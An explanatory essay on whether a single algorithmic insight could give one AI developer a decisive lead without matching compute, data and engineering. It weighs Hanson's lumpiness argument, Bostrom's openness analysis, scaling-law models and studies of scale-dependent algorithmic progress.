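# Why an algorithmic insight may not give a decisive lead in AI without compute, data and engineering

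## What does the argument say, and what is it a reply to?

An AI takeoff is the period when AI systems go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how fast a takeoff would be and how local, meaning whether many developers would advance together or one would leave the rest behind. Some expect a single developer to pull ahead because it has found a new idea about how to build AI that nobody else has. The complementarity argument, a reply to this view, is that such an idea is of little use to a developer without the computers, data and engineers to exploit it, so developers that already have these would gain the most.

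Developers train a modern AI model by running it on a large body of data and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to improve its outputs. Compute is the computing work used to train, test and run the model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP) or hours of chip time. In this debate, an insight is a new idea about a model's architecture, training or use of data that lets a developer get more capability from the same resources.

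### One team, one insight

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gave an unusually concrete version of the disputed scenario ("foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff). He thinks that large language models will never scale to superintelligence, and that someone will eventually find a different kind of learning algorithm, closer to the one in the human brain. He guesses that training a human-level system would then take about one consumer gaming GPU, the graphics chip in a home computer. He expects perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further research between the first impressive results and superintelligence. A small team could do that much research before the rest of the world had reacted.

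The team would end up with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, meaning technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination" (quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, 2023). This requires far more than being ahead. In *Superintelligence 7*, a post for an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out in the comments that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output. Another commenter thought the requirement too strong, since a project could steal what it did not produce, or could aim at a narrow target such as the world's armies. The size of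 lead that counts as decisive is therefore in dispute, and a tenfold improvement in some training method is far smaller than most of the proposed thresholds.

Others who expect a decisive advantage are thinking of large national efforts. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, for the view that a lead of only months could be decisive if AI systems began to improve AI very rapidly. If he is right, a rival that takes a year to copy an insight could be too late.

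### Hanson's answer: most advances are small

The economist Robin Hanson has argued against the one-team scenario since 2008, at first in exchanges with Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known advocate. His objection concerns lumpiness, or how much progress comes from a few large advances instead of many small ones.

Lumpiness matters because it links the pace of progress to who leads. If capability grows through thousands of small improvements found by many teams, no team can hold many more of them than its rivals, and each can buy or copy what the others find. But if a single innovation provides a large share of the total, the team that finds it may jump far ahead. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson calls a sudden local takeoff unlikely because innovation is rarely that lumpy.

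He laid out his evidence in an interview the same year, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. Studies of innovation in general find that most of it consists of many small advances, with a bigger one now and then. He recalls a record of the best locomotive at each date since about 1800, in which the largest jumps make up a small fraction of the total improvement. For academic research he uses citations as a measure, and the most-cited papers account for a fairly small part of all citations, in every field alike. He accepts that AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, was a lump, but says that computing has produced lumps of that size for seventy years.

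The citation evidence is weaker than the rest. Hanson allows that fields may differ in lumpiness "in some more fundamental sense" that citations do not capture, and a measure that gives the same result for every field cannot distinguish lumpy fields from smooth ones. One period of progress in language models also fits his view badly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues attribute 88% of their estimated training-efficiency gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes, and the size of both gains depended on how much compute the developer used.

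### Granting the insight

If Hanson is wrong about AI and one team does find a very large advance, his argument no longer applies. The complementarity argument starts from that case, because its proponents can grant an insight of any size and still ask what the team will run it on.

Hanson makes a similar point in the interview when he says that big insights usually need many small matching insights before they work. But he means additional ideas, and he uses them to explain why progress looks smooth. The complementarity argument is mostly about chips, data and people, and which developer has them. Either reply could therefore fail without the other. Evidence of a huge single breakthrough would damage only Hanson's case, while a method that ran on almost no hardware would damage only the complementarity argument.

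Set out in steps, the argument has four premises.

1. Capability needs several inputs at once: an insight, and also compute, data and engineering skill.
2. The inputs other than the insight are scarce, and some developers hold far more of them than others.
3. A developer that lacks these inputs needs time to obtain them.
4. Rivals learn the insight, by copying it or by finding it themselves, before the discoverer has obtained the other inputs.

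From these, proponents draw two conclusions:

- Small groups seldom win a decisive lead from an insight alone.
- Incumbents, the developers that already hold large stocks of compute, data and engineering skill, gain most from an insight, whoever found it.

Both sides agree that AI capability depends on several inputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) names compute, algorithms and data as the three drivers of progress at the frontier. It estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency two- to sixfold, and training datasets about two and a half times. The argument also requires complementarity, which means that more of one input makes another more valuable. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use the strength of that relation to test whether a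 shortage of one input can hold up the rest. In the extreme case that they model, better algorithms add nothing until the developer has enough compute to use them. Even the milder case is a problem for a small team. If a team has a hundredth of the leader's compute, a method that makes compute go ten times as far still leaves it ten times behind, even before the leader adopts the method.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses data on 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. A model at the 95th percentile of training compute used 1,321 times as much as a model at the 5th. That ratio overstates the gap between developers, because large companies train small models too and compute budgets rose throughout the period. Still, the spread is wide enough that few insights would make up for it. Mertens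 and colleagues think it unlikely that any single firm or country can sustain dominance in AI without superior access to compute, which is close to a modern statement of the whole argument.

The premise about time is weaker than it looks, because a team that can demonstrate a remarkable result can raise money and rent chips, perhaps faster than anyone could build a data centre. The outcome therefore depends on how long the discoverer takes to get the other inputs compared with the imitation lag, which is the time between one developer's use of an insight and its effective use by rivals.

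The imitation lag shortens when researchers publish their work or change employers. Spies and hackers may also shorten it by stealing a finished model. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a developer that cannot prevent the theft of its model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces, is unlikely to gain a huge advantage in capability. It adds that this holds only if the thieves are skilled enough to use and improve what they steal, so here complementarity works against the imitator.

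Secrecy lengthens the time other companies take to catch up. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) lists reasons why an innovation might not spread from a frontier company: it may depend on proprietary data, the company may keep it secret, or it may suit only that company's own combination of models, hardware and supporting software. An innovation of the last kind would not spread even if everybody knew about it. In the paper's model, laggards still catch up in the long run as long as some progress is shared, but the complementarity argument requires them to catch up before the lead becomes decisive.

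The conclusion that small groups seldom win depends on all four premises. If rivals took long enough to learn the insight, for example, a small group could acquire enough money and chips to become a large one. The conclusion that incumbents gain most requires that they learn the insight and that it work about as well with a large stock of compute as with a small one. An insight that helped only small models would do little for the developer with the biggest data centre. Even if incumbents do gain most, one of them might still win a decisive lead.

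Byrnes agrees with the argument that AI needs compute, but he thinks it will need so little that nobody will run short or have to wait for it. His estimate of 0 to 30 person-years of engineering would likewise make the wait for engineering short. In *Foom & Doom 1* he expects that tens of thousands of actors could train a superintelligence once the method was known, so the discoverer's lead would come almost entirely from being early. He offers the one-GPU figure as a guess, based on his opinions about what the brain computes, and he and the argument's proponents disagree largely over whether that guess is close to right.

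### Bostrom on open algorithms

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) is the best-known early statement of the link between shared ideas and the power of compute. Bostrom considered what would happen if AI developers released their code and published their findings promptly. If everyone has the same algorithms, he reasoned, unequal access to computation and data is the main remaining reason one developer's systems could be better than another's. He expected that more developers would then be near the state of the art and that the race among them would be tighter.

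Bostrom starts from a policy of openness. In the complementarity argument, rivals instead learn the insight through leaks, imitation and independent discovery, so his claim applies there only to the extent that they do learn it. He also wrote when Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences.

The same paper gives the economic reasoning behind the claim that incumbents gain. Bostrom asks why a firm would innovate if everyone could copy the result. One of his answers is that the firm may own a complementary asset, something the new idea makes more valuable. In his example, a mining company that invents a way to reach previously inaccessible ore still profits when others freely copy the technique, because it owns deposits. An inventor who owned no mine would have to find another way to profit. Bostrom also notes that copying takes time and effort,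 so an originator can have an effective monopoly for a while, even on an idea it has published.

He then asks who would end up with influence. In 2017 he thought computing power was fairly widely distributed, easy to buy with enough money and, to some extent, possible for governments to control, whereas breakthroughs made in secret might be "more lumpy, stochastic, and local". Equal access to algorithms would therefore make the distribution of influence after advanced AI arrived more like the distribution of wealth and power before it. He was less sure about data, because many important data sets were proprietary and many others public, and he thought the effect would depend on which kind mattered most at the relevant stage.

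Bostrom illustrates an effect in the other direction with a model that he calls too simple to be realistic. Suppose that building an advanced AI takes $k$ key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at rate $r$ per year. After $y$ years, a lone researcher has found a particular idea with probability $p = 1 - e^{-ry}$, and all of them with probability $p^k$. A team of $n$ people who pool their work finds each idea with the higher probability $q = 1 - e^{-rny}$, so its chance of success is $(q/p)^k$ times the lone researcher's, a ratio that grows quickly with $k$.

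If $ry = 0.1$ and three ideas are missing, a team of ten has about a 25% chance of finding them all. The chance that at least one of ten people working separately, without sharing results, finds all three is about 0.9%. If only one idea is missing, the chance is 63% in both cases. Secrecy thus favours large groups, which can make all the discoveries in-house. With openness, everyone reaches the point where only one idea is missing, and a large group then has no advantage beyond its headcount.

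So for Bostrom, whether openness helps existing powers depends on whether the bottleneck is hardware or software. If it is hardware, shared algorithms strengthen whoever can pay for the most computing. If the hardware already exists and only a final algorithmic invention is missing (a hardware overhang), shared algorithms improve a small group's odds. In 2017, Bostrom thought it was unclear which would be the bottleneck.

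## How do an insight and compute combine to produce capability?

Whether hardware or software is the bottleneck depends on how the two combine. In *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020) asked whether methods that learn from fewer examples would erode the position of the companies that own the most data. They found this only partly true, because those companies also get better results from the new methods. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) applied this reasoning to compute in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their simple model, better methods help every developer, and the ones with the most compute stay ahead.

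### The access effect and the performance effect

In the model, the performance $p$ that a developer can reach depends on its compute budget $b$, counted in operations:

$$p = f_a(b)$$

Performance $p$ is something researchers can measure directly, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. The function $f_a$ represents algorithmic efficiency and gives the performance a developer gets from a compute budget $b$. When algorithms improve between dates $t$ and $t+1$, performance rises at every budget, so $f_a^{t+1}(b) > f_a^t(b)$. The budget depends on how much money $i$ the developer invests and on the price of chips, so $b = f_h(i)$. Performance is therefore $p = f_a(f_h(i))$, and cheaper chips and better algorithms both raise the performance that a dollar buys. For example, together they cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection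 of labelled pictures, from over 1,000 dollars in 2017 to 5 dollars in 2021.

When an algorithmic insight makes training more efficient, developers can reach a given level of performance with less investment. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect, because more developers can now afford that level. A given investment also yields more performance than before, which they call the performance effect. A method that lets a small company match last year's best model therefore also lets the largest companies build a better one.

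Large companies seem to use efficiency gains to build more capable models. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that such gains typically lead developers to spend more on training. He argued that a more capable model is worth so much to them that they put all the savings into building one.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate the two effects with three kinds of actor: a large compute investor, a secondary actor with a moderate budget, and an individual or small research group. They suppose that a model gains a useful ability, "Capability X", once its performance passes a certain level. At time 0 nobody can reach that level. As efficiency rises, the large investor reaches it at time 1, the secondary actor at time 2, and the individual or small group at time 3. A later summary by Heim and Pilz, *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means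 for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, adds a more advanced Capability Y, which the large investor already has by the time the secondary actor reaches X.

This order of arrival follows almost directly from assuming that each actor's spending stays constant, that everyone receives each improvement at the same moment, and that nobody uses a model somebody else trained. Under those conditions, ranking actors by performance gives the same order as ranking them by budget. Pilz and colleagues then relax all three assumptions. AI companies' investment rose about thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest investors, which widens the gap. Large companies can also hire more researchers, find many of the advances first and keep them secret. But some of them publish their models' parameters, which lets small groups use models they could not have afforded to train.

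Mertens and colleagues found what looks like both effects at once in real models. The training compute of the top-scoring model in their data grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while algorithmic progress shared across the field was worth a factor of 7.5, and they attribute 80 to 90% of performance differences at the frontier to compute. For a fixed and fairly low score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the compute that a major developer needed fell about 50-fold. Better methods therefore greatly reduced the compute needed to reach an old level of performance but did much less to set a new one. The frontier result depends heavily on a comparison of two models, Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and GPT-4.5 made comparatively poor use of its compute, so the 80 to 90% estimate may be somewhat too high.

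### Thresholds, ceilings and contests

The value of a lead in performance depends on the task. Language models trained with little compute struggle to write coherent sentences, but with more compute they become good enough to run a chatbot. When usefulness jumps at a threshold like this, the leader benefits, because the first efficiency gain that puts the threshold within reach does so only for the developer with the largest budget. That developer has few or no competitors until further gains arrive. Tucker and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example of a product with almost no mass market until it passes some level of reliability.

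A performance ceiling helps followers catch up. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times the compute could gain less than one percentage point. Near such a ceiling, better algorithms improve the leader's results less and less (the performance effect) but still reduce the compute that everyone else needs to match them (the access effect), so the gap closes. The leader may still keep its customers if it has built the model into products they already use.

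The leader also benefits in zero-sum competition, where one side gains only what another loses. Pilz and colleagues mention lawsuits and algorithmic trading, in which a slightly faster trader can take all of a small profit. An improvement that everyone shares doesn't change the ranking, and if the reward depends on rank alone, a tiny performance advantage is worth as much as a huge one.

Tucker and colleagues add that a developer's gain from a better system also depends on what it has besides data and compute. If a better recommendation system raises user engagement by 5%, a company with a billion users gains far more than a company with a million. The users are a complementary asset, like the ore deposits in Bostrom's example.

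### Two meanings of complementarity

None of this yet says what happens when one developer has an insight and the rest do not. For that it helps to write the two inputs separately. Effective compute is physical compute $C$ multiplied by algorithmic efficiency $A$:

$$E = A \times C$$

If an insight raises $A$ from 1 to 3, each unit of compute achieves as much as three did before, so in this sense $A$ and $C$ are complements. But the same formula also allows an insight to replace compute. A developer can reach $E = 6$ with six units of compute and the old method, or with two units and the new one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a roughly similar case, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released about a month earlier, with around a fifth of the training compute. This shows that methods can replace compute, but OpenAI was an incumbent with plenty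 of chips, so it doesn't show that outsiders can catch up this way.

The formula also puts no upper limit on $A$. If $A$ is large enough, any amount of compute is sufficient, even a single gaming GPU. Byrnes could therefore accept $E = A \times C$ without changing his forecast.

Algorithmic efficiency, $A$, multiplies compute partly by definition. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute required for a given level of capability. The compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026, so $A$ rose 700-fold on that measure. A gain measured this way multiplies compute at the level where it was measured, but the same factor may not apply to a much bigger model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* therefore treats the compute-equivalent gain from a method as a function of compute, not a single number.

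Economists also use "complements" in a stronger sense, for inputs that are poor replacements for each other. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which is high when one input can easily stand in for the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard production function for inputs with a constant $\sigma$. With algorithms and training compute as the inputs, and equal weights, it looks like this:

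$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}C^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

At $\sigma = 1$ this becomes $\sqrt{AC}$, which ranks developers exactly as $A \times C$ does. Below 1, output has a ceiling whenever one of the inputs is fixed. Take $\sigma = \tfrac{1}{2}$, where the function simplifies to

$$Y = \frac{2AC}{A + C}$$

A developer with $C = 1$ and $A = 1$ has an output of 1. An insight that raises $A$ to 10 increases output only to 1.82. Raising $A$ to 100 gives 1.98, and no insight can bring output to 2.

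An incumbent with $C = 10$ produces 1.82 before the insight, compared with the small developer's 1. If both get the insight, the incumbent's output rises to 10 and the small developer's to 1.82, so the incumbent's advantage grows from 1.8 times to 5.5 times. Under $A \times C$, the advantage would be tenfold both before and after. The claim that incumbents gain most from an insight is therefore rather weak if algorithms multiply compute, because everyone's effective compute grows by the same factor and the incumbent gains more only in absolute terms. With a ceiling, the incumbent also gains more in proportion.

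Whitfill and Wu estimate $\sigma$ for the compute and human labour that go into AI research, not for training, where it would be useful to know. Their estimates also vary widely. One version of their model gives 2.58, meaning that the inputs replace each other easily, and another gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would mean that they hardly replace each other at all. Both come from 27 observations of four companies.

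Cunningham and colleagues describe one way in which a ceiling could arise inside the training process. Suppose that training involves two necessary processes whose compute costs add up, so that

$$\frac{1}{A} = \frac{1}{A_1} + \frac{1}{A_2}$$

If two parts of training use equal amounts of compute, an insight that eliminates the compute for one can only halve the total. If the low-level code that runs on the chips already achieves 50% of what the hardware allows, improving that code can at most double its performance. An insight on the scale that Byrnes imagines would have to reduce the compute needed for every major part of training, or replace the whole procedure. Byrnes expects a replacement, so this argument counts mainly against smaller claims that a single trick within the current approach would put its inventor far ahead.

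### A leader with ten times the compute

Suppose that algorithms simply multiply compute, which is the more favourable case for the small developer. A leader can train a model with $10^{27}$ FLOP and a follower with $10^{26}$. These sizes are realistic, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that the largest known training run, Grok 4, used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Suppose also that some important capability needs $2 \times 10^{27}$ effective FLOP, which neither developer can reach at the start.

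The follower discovers a method that makes its compute three times as effective and keeps it secret. Its effective compute rises to $3 \times 10^{26}$, which puts it 3.3 times behind the leader instead of 10. To overtake the leader with a single insight, it would need one worth more than 10×. Amodei writes in his essay that every frontier company regularly finds improvements of about 1.2×, sometimes finds one of about 2×, and once in a while finds one of about 10×. Even one improvement of the rarest kind would only bring the follower level with the leader.

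| Who has the insight | Leader's effective FLOP | Follower's effective FLOP | Who is ahead | Who reaches the capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $10^{27}$ | $10^{26}$ | Leader, by 10× | Neither |
| Follower only (3×) | $10^{27}$ | $3 \times 10^{26}$ | Leader, by 3.3× | Neither |
| Both (3×) | $3 \times 10^{27}$ | $3 \times 10^{26}$ | Leader, by 10× | Leader |
| Follower only (20×) | $10^{27}$ | $2 \times 10^{27}$ | Follower, by 2× | Follower |
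| Both (20×) | $2 \times 10^{28}$ | $2 \times 10^{27}$ | Leader, by 10× | Both |

Once the leader copies the 3× method, the gap is 10× again. The leader now has $3 \times 10^{27}$ effective FLOP, so it reaches the capability, while the follower that made the discovery does not. To get there first through an insight alone, the follower would need one worth 20× and would have to use it before the leader found out.

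If both developers keep up the recent fivefold yearly growth in compute, a 10× gap delays the follower by about 17 months and a 3.3× gap by about 9 months. The follower's insight therefore shortens its delay by about 8 months, for as long as the insight stays secret. Without any insight, the leader would reach the capability after about 5 months just by adding chips. The follower, with its 3× method, would take about 14 months, assuming it can expand as fast as the largest companies in the industry.

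The table makes the argument look stronger than it is in one respect, because it measures the gap in effective compute rather than how much more the leader's model can do, which is what matters.

### Will modest models catch up?

The main objection to the argument comes from Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), who argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that returns to compute diminish strongly. They expect "meek" models, which are trained on a small fixed budget, to eventually come close to the best ones. If they are right, having ten or even a thousand times more compute will eventually give an incumbent very little advantage.

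Their starting point is an empirical scaling law for language models. It relates compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

$$L = 1070\,C^{-0.155} + 1.7$$

However much compute a developer uses, loss does not fall below 1.7, and each doubling of compute removes only about a tenth of what remains above that floor. Gundlach and colleagues then compare two developers that both start with a budget of 1,000 dollars, or about $10^{20}$ FLOP. One goes on spending 1,000 dollars a year. The other multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Both benefit from the same improvements in hardware, 1.4× a year, and in algorithms, 2.8× a year. After $t$ years the difference in loss is

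$$\Delta L = 1070\left[\left(3.92^{\,t}\,C_0\right)^{-0.155} - \left((3.92 \times 3.6)^{t}\,C_0\right)^{-0.155}\right]$$

where $C_0$ is the starting compute and 3.92 is the combined yearly gain from hardware and algorithms. The difference grows at first, peaks at about 0.2 after a little over three years, and then shrinks. After ten years the big spender is paying over 300,000 times as much as the other, and its advantage in loss is less than half of what it was at the peak. An older scaling law with a smaller exponent delays the peak to about ten years but does not prevent the decline.

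This is a serious problem for the claim that incumbents gain most, but it offers much less support for the lone discoverer. In the model, the meek developer catches up because all algorithmic progress reaches every developer at the same time, so convergence depends on insights spreading. If meek models do catch up, no developer has a lasting lead, and the team with the secret method would lose its advantage in the same way as the company with the big data centre.

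Whether an insight and compute are complements also depends on what one counts as output. Tucker and colleagues appeal to the chain rule of calculus to argue that an improvement which multiplies data makes additional data more valuable, but this does not quite follow from the chain rule. In terms of compute, if performance is $f(AC)$, the value of one more unit of compute is $A\,f'(AC)$. A better algorithm raises $A$ and, with diminishing returns, lowers $f'$. If performance rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the two effects cancel exactly, and an insight adds the same amount to everyone's performance. With the scaling law for loss, the fall in $f'$ outweighs the rise in $A$, so a better algorithm makes extra compute less valuable and reduces the small developer's loss by more than the large one's. An insight and compute are complements in the sense the argument requires only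 if performance keeps rising as a positive power of effective compute.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which shares three of its five authors with the meek models paper, reaches a more qualified conclusion in which the outcome depends on how performance is measured. It proves that if the measure has an upper bound, as a test score does, the gap between meek and frontier models goes to zero in the long run. If the measure has no upper bound, the gap closes only when performance grows more slowly than $\log\log C$, which is extremely slow. One important unbounded measure is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a person would take. That length has been growing roughly exponentially, so on this measure the gap keeps widening.

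Both kinds of measure can apply to the same model. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a system whose accuracy on a task improves from 99% to 99.9%. Its test score rises by less than one percentage point, but the expected number of tasks it completes before its first error rises from 99 to 999, which could determine whether people are willing to leave it unsupervised.

Improvements of that size take a lot of compute, however. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* estimates that halving a model's error rate takes roughly 90 times the training compute under the scaling law above. On the same assumptions, the leader with 10 times the follower's effective compute would make about 30% fewer errors per step and could complete tasks about 1.4 times as long. That advantage is lasting but not obviously overwhelming. Amodei thinks the same ratio matters much more, and suggests that another factor of ten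 in training may be the difference between an undergraduate and a PhD student. His estimate is an informed guess about skill, while the other is calculated from prediction error. Much of the disagreement about how far ahead an incumbent is concerns which estimate is closer to the truth.

A modest advantage may be enough to win a contest. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* gives the example of chess, where any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, but a program with more compute can still keep beating one with less. Gundlach and colleagues had already noted in 2025 that an opponent with exponentially growing compute might keep pulling away in competitive games, at least until play became nearly perfect. A struggle for a decisive strategic advantage would presumably also be a contest, since the other side would have AI systems too. Some parts of it, such as finding weaknesses in an opponent's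 software while the opponent is repairing them, favor whoever is slightly better or faster.

Gundlach and colleagues were also unsure whether their result would hold for newer kinds of training. They attributed convergence to all the models learning to predict the same human text, which contains only so much to learn. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, has no such fixed body of material. According to Amodei, companies were working by early 2025 to raise their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

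Thresholds are a problem for the objection even where convergence happens. If a capability requires a fixed level of performance, meek developers will eventually reach it, but the leader will reach it first and be the only one with the capability for a while. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* accepts that the gap on bounded measures rises before it falls and that convergence may take a long time. A developer trying to make a temporary lead permanent would have to do so in that interval, so it might not help its rivals that they would have caught up in ten or twenty years.

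## Do the largest algorithmic gains go to developers with the most compute?

In the example of the leader and the follower, the method gave both developers a 3× gain. A real method may help one more than the other if its efficiency gain is scale-dependent, meaning that the size of the gain changes with the amount of compute used. If the most important insights work best at large scale, an incumbent that copies one gains more from it than the small team that found it, both proportionally and in absolute terms.

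The best evidence that past insights were like this comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues. They started from an estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), based on hundreds of language models, that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out which inventions produced this gain, they trained small models with and without them.

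### Small changes and large ones

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. The team swapped a small transformer's components, one at a time, for older versions and measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same loss. For most components, it needed less than twice as much.

They also trained LSTMs, the networks that dominated language modelling before the transformer and that read text one word at a time. Replacing an LSTM with a modern transformer, with all the refinements they tested, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9 at small scale. Multiplying the gains measured separately gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. The team estimated from other papers that improvements they had not tested, such as better training data, added less than another factor of 10. The total is therefore under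 100×, far short of 22,000×.

They suspected that the missing gains appeared only with more compute. To check, they trained transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and LSTMs of similar sizes. For each design they fitted a curve to the best loss it reached with a given amount of compute $C$:

$$L_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093} \qquad\quad L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

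The transformer has a larger exponent than the LSTM, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. A transformer with older components had an exponent of 0.089 and improved almost as fast as a modern one, which suggests that the later refinements help small and large developers about equally.

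The other scale-dependent change the team identifies is a better way of splitting compute between a larger model and more training data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any increase in compute on model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that model size and data should grow together. The team calculated how much compute a developer would have wasted by following the 2020 advice, without running experiments. Its formula gives a gain of about 1.2× for a developer with $10^{20}$ FLOP and 3.7× for one with $1.3 \times 10^{22}$, the amount the team assumes for 2023.

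When they extended the fitted curves to that budget, the gain from replacing LSTMs with early transformers grew to 352×. Multiplying this by 3.7× from Chinchilla and 2.6× from everything else gives a total of about 3,360×. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale, which is used because the gains multiply.

### Did larger developers benefit more?

The team infers that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with large budgets. It estimates that a developer training with $10^{16}$ FLOP may have gained only about 20× from a decade of better algorithms, less than the 32× that Moore's law would have given it through better chips. Cunningham and colleagues report the same result as yearly rates of 1.5× at small scale and 2.5× at the frontier. After five years at those rates, the small developer's methods would have become nearly 8 times as efficient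 and the large developer's nearly 100 times.

The study's weak point is its extrapolation from fits that start at $10^{16}$ FLOP to a 2023 budget about a million times larger. A small error in the slope therefore becomes a huge error in the result. When the team changed the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the curves in place at $10^{16}$ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. A less careful way of varying the exponents gave a range of 17× to 2.16 million×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the progress in both tests, so the study is much better evidence that large developers gained more than it is for any particular figure.

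A better-tuned LSTM might also narrow the gap, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but have published very little about scaling LSTMs. It is unclear how many developers followed the 2020 advice. The team compared methods rather than companies, so the claim about who benefited is an inference from how much compute each kind of developer had.

Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress was biased toward large scale, but suggest another possible cause, which is that developers had more compute every year and so looked for methods that suited it. If so, scale dependence is partly a result of what researchers were searching for, and a group with few chips might look for, and find, different kinds of insights.

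### Evidence from other methods

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, classified well-known methods as compute-dependent or compute-independent and tested several of them on small versions of GPT-2. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, described the team's early results, in which three compute-independent methods together gave a gain of about 3.5× on a model with 165 million parameters. The revised version of *Rethinking LLM Advancement* instead reports a combined gain of 3.5× on a model with about 50 million parameters and 1.8× on one with about 110 million, so the gains from even these methods may depend on scale.

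Two of the methods that the team classed as compute-dependent were simplified forms of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer relates words to one another. Both made the smaller model less efficient, multiplying its efficiency by 0.52 and 0.67. These figures rose with model size, as expected, to 0.96 and 0.93 on the larger model, but neither method became an improvement. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the team stopped training after about a twelfth of the steps that a full-size model needs.

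For the transformer itself, Sanderson and colleagues used the translation results in the original 2017 paper. One older system used $7.7 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, and a transformer did at least as well with $3.3 \times 10^{18}$. From this and a similar comparison, they put the gain at 20 to 50×, while Josephson puts it at 10 to 50×. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives a somewhat higher figure of 77× for the compute levels of 2017. This rough agreement gives some support to the early part of the extrapolation, but not to the much longer stretch from 2017 to 2023.

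The share of progress that depends on scale could be higher than 88%. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points to mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues counted this design as a constant gain of 2×. Two other studies found that the gain grows with compute, and estimated it at 7× with $10^{22}$ FLOP and 20× with $10^{20}$. These estimates are hard to reconcile, but both are well above 2×.

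Some methods favour developers with less compute. Removing low-quality text from the training data helps when compute is scarce, but one study that Forethought cites found that the benefit shrinks as compute grows, and that developers with enough compute do best without filtering.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns loss in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, which probably also works better at scale, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before it can learn from its successes. Nobody has measured how this gain grows with scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which estimates progress from test scores, assumes that a better algorithm raises capability by the same amount regardless of how much compute is used. Testing that assumption would require comparisons at very different amounts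 of compute, which the paper leaves to future work.

### What sharing does to the gap

Suppose that the follower, with $10^{26}$ FLOP, discovers a method that is worth 10× to it, and that the gain grows as compute to the power 0.2:

$$g(C) = 10 \left(\frac{C}{10^{26}}\right)^{0.2}$$

The same method would multiply the leader's $10^{27}$ FLOP by $10 \times 10^{0.2} = 15.8$. While the follower keeps the method secret, both developers have $10^{27}$ effective FLOP. Once the leader copies it, the leader has $1.58 \times 10^{28}$, which is 15.8 times as much as the follower, compared with 10 times as much before the follower discovered the method.

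| How the gain changes with compute | Gain for the follower | Gain for the leader | Leader's advantage once both have the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinks (power −0.2) | 10× | 6.3× | 6.3× |
| Constant | 10× | 10× | 10× |
| Grows (power 0.2) | 10× | 15.8× | 15.8× |
| Grows as fast as the transformer's (power 0.39) | 10× | 24.5× | 24.5× |

The last exponent comes from the fitted curves for transformers and LSTMs, since $0.093/0.067 - 1 \approx 0.39$. When an insight like the transformer spread, it would therefore more than double the leader's advantage in effective compute.

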